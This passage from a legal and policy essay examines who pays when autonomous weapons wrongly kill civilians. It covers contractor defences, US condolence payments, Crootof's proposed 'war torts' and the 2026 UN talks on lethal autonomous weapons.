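Contractors have a separate defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). The case concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned because he could not get out through the escape hatch. A manufacturer is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that it knew about but the government did not.

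This defence may suit learned software less well than it suits a hatch. A government can specify an error rate and a list of target types, but nobody writes precise specifications for how a trained model tells an ambulance from a tank. A court might therefore attribute a flaw in how the model does this to the company. The duty to warn gives a company a reason to disclose defects it has found, but no reason to look for more.

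Victims occasionally win in court. In 2022 a Dutch court held the Netherlands liable for bombing a walled compound in Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007, because the state had not shown that it had sufficient grounds for treating the compound as a military target. If courts place this burden of proof on the attacking state, a missing targeting log would weaken the state's case instead of the victims'.

### Condolence payments

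Most of the money the United States pays for mistaken attacks is given voluntarily. Officers may offer a condolence payment to express sympathy without admitting fault. This can be quick, and the victim's family does not have to prove a breach. But the family has no right to the money and usually nowhere to appeal if the officers refuse or offer too little.

The amounts have differed enormously:

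| Attack | What the United States paid for deaths and injuries |
|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims: $300,000 for each wage-earner and $150,000 for each other person |
| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | $4.5 million for three deaths and more than 20 injuries |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury |

The United States admitted no legal liability in any of these cases. A wage-earner's family in the Iranian settlement received fifty times as much as a bereaved family in Kunduz. Part of the gap reflects local incomes, but a government also negotiated for the victims in the first two cases, and Iran had a case pending in court. The military also set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital in Kunduz, while 42 payments of $6,000 would total about $250,000.

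Many families get no offer of payment. In her reporting on the Iraq and Syria files, Khan found fewer than a dozen condolence payments. Congress made $3 million available for such payments in 2020, but the Pentagon's report on that year recorded none.

Pacholska also argues that these payments show very little about which attacks were lawful, because governments pay without admitting liability even after obvious violations. This weakens the argument of some lawyers, who cite the payments as evidence that states don't regard honest mistakes as breaches.

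### War torts

In *War torts*, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof (2016) argues that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations of the law of armed conflict without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that nobody should be criminally liable when that happens. She proposes making the state liable instead, which would give victims something firmer than a voluntary payment. A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which the person responsible owes damages. A "war tort" would be a serious violation of the law of armed conflict for which a state is liable.

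A prosecutor charging a war crime has to prove the accused's mens rea, and a convicted individual may go to prison. In a war tort case, the claimant would have to prove the violation and the harm, and the state that used the weapon would pay. The same attack could be both a war crime and a war tort. If a commander recklessly attacked a city with a weapon that could not tell civilians from soldiers, a court could convict him and his state could still owe damages.

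States have already accepted liability without fault for another dangerous machine, the space object. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches one is liable for damage it does on the ground. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, without either government having to establish whether any Soviet engineer had made a mistake.

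The hardest test for Crootof's proposal is an error that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose an autonomous drone passes 30,000 realistic trials without an error, and lawyers approve it for attacking missile launchers in a particular region. Low sun then reflects off a lorry carrying window panes, and the reflections make the software classify the lorry as a launcher. The drone attacks, killing the driver and his two daughters, even though the testers, the lawyers and the commander all did their jobs well.

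No one has committed a crime, and if honest mistakes are not breaches, the state owes nothing under the ordinary rules. It is less clear whether the deaths are a war tort. Crootof's 2016 version of the war tort requires a serious violation, and she assumes that a weapon's action can be such a violation even if no human was at fault. A government that regards honest mistakes as lawful would answer that there was no violation and so no tort. On that view, her proposal would not cover the kind of case she designed it for.

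A later article by Crootof, published in 2022 in the New York University Law Review, avoids the problem by extending the idea to all weapons and to lawful acts, so that states would have to pay for any civilian harm they cause in armed conflict. The lorry driver's widow would then have to show only that the drone had killed her family. There is a good argument for paying her, because the state took the risk for its own benefit and her family was harmed without having any say in the decision.

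### Consent, price and equal treatment

States would have to agree to pay, and those that use the most force would expect to pay the most. The space treaty is only mildly encouraging, because satellites rarely cause damage and launching states don't want them to, whereas armed forces fire weapons in order to destroy things. After Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, a UN commission paid about 1.5 million claimants $52.4 billion from Iraqi oil revenues, but Iraq accepted this arrangement only after losing the war. Claimants did not have to show that each attack was unlawful, because the commission's rules covered direct losses from the invasion, including damage done by the forces fighting Iraq.

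The Council of Europe began registering claims for damage in Ukraine in 2024, and in December 2025 more than thirty states signed a treaty to create a commission that would decide them. Russia has not agreed to pay. National schemes seem more achievable than a worldwide treaty, since Congress would not need any other state's consent to make condolence payments a legal right for people harmed by American forces.

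People also worry that payment would be treated as permission to harm. In an experiment published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had Israeli day-care centres fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as a service they could buy rather than a discourtesy. An officer might similarly come to see civilian deaths as an expense that his government had already covered.

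The strength of the objection depends partly on how much a government must pay for each death. Suppose that better sensors would cost $2 million and prevent five wrongful deaths. A government that cared only about money would buy them if it had to pay more than $400,000 per death. The sensors would save it $30,000 in compensation at the Kunduz rate and $1.5 million at the higher Iranian rate, so it would not buy them at either rate. Low payments would therefore change little, and they might also make officials feel that they had settled the matter. Still, many families now receive nothing, and it is hard to see why paying nothing would restrain a government better than paying $400,000 per death. Criminal law would also have to remain in force, so that nobody could pay to excuse a reckless attack.

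The objection from human mistakes is harder to answer if war torts cover only autonomous weapons. A child who loses her parents to a soldier's honest mistake needs as much help as one who loses them to an autonomous weapon's error. Unequal treatment could also push armed forces towards the more dangerous choice. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 100 people in a campaign and machines would wrongly kill 40. If the state owed $300,000 for each death caused by a machine and nothing for those caused by soldiers, it would pay $12 million in compensation for using the machines and none for using the soldiers. Crootof's 2022 version removes this incentive by covering both, but this would make the scheme much more expensive and governments less likely to accept it.

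### What governments have agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. On 4 September 2026 the treaty's expert group adopted a report. According to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the report sets out, by consensus, the elements of a possible instrument.

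In November a review conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, so it is still unclear whether any future rules will be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition.

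The governments' positions were already clear in September. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, while Austria wanted the agreed elements to become the basis for negotiating a protocol, according to the United Nations' transcript of a preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye objects to the group's work becoming the basis for any binding instrument. These governments would have to accept more under a compensation scheme than under anything they were debating.

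The accountability section of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working text of December 2025, holds that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons, because responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine. Under the text, states must operate the weapons within a responsible human chain of command, ensure individual accountability, and take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations. They should also give operators understandable interfaces, instructions and training. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, welcomes the passage on not transferring responsibility to machines in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), but adds that accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapons.

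The December text requires "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating, reporting and responding to incidents that may involve violations. The word "internal" would allow an armed force to investigate itself, as most already do. The text does not require anyone to interview survivors or publish the findings. A government that regarded honest mistakes as lawful might also conclude that an incident did not need investigating, although it could hardly know before investigating that the mistake was honest.

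The text does not mention compensation or any other remedy for victims. The general rules of state responsibility would still apply, but victims would gain no new way to use them.

The group changed the December draft before adopting the report. According to a transcript published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the day before adoption that he had reworded two late paragraphs to reflect states' varying obligations. He had cut one back so that it would not interfere in "internal matters". That could describe the duty to investigate, but he did not say what the paragraph covered. He removed another paragraph because some delegations would not accept the word "shall" and a weaker word might dilute existing obligations. Austria regretted the removal and said the paragraph had dealt with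 manufacturing, among other things.

The report still contains measures on responsibility and accountability, as the chair told the preparatory meeting. The draft that went into the final session also required the weapons' operation to be traceable and explainable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) welcomed this in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Traceability would help victims if their lawyers could obtain the records. The ICRC wanted to add two provisions, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the others to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. These provisions would prevent some of the harm but would not compensate victims. In *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, Kuwali, a Malawian general and law professor, recommends that victims have access to effective remedies,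 including compensation.

The agreed elements would also not cover many of the errors that software contributes to. They describe an autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and attack a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL:Talk! points out that this definition could include sensors and analytical software that merely work together with such a weapon. But at Minab, as far as is publicly known, people approved the target and launched the missiles, so rules based on these elements would probably not have covered the attack on the school, even if every government had accepted them.
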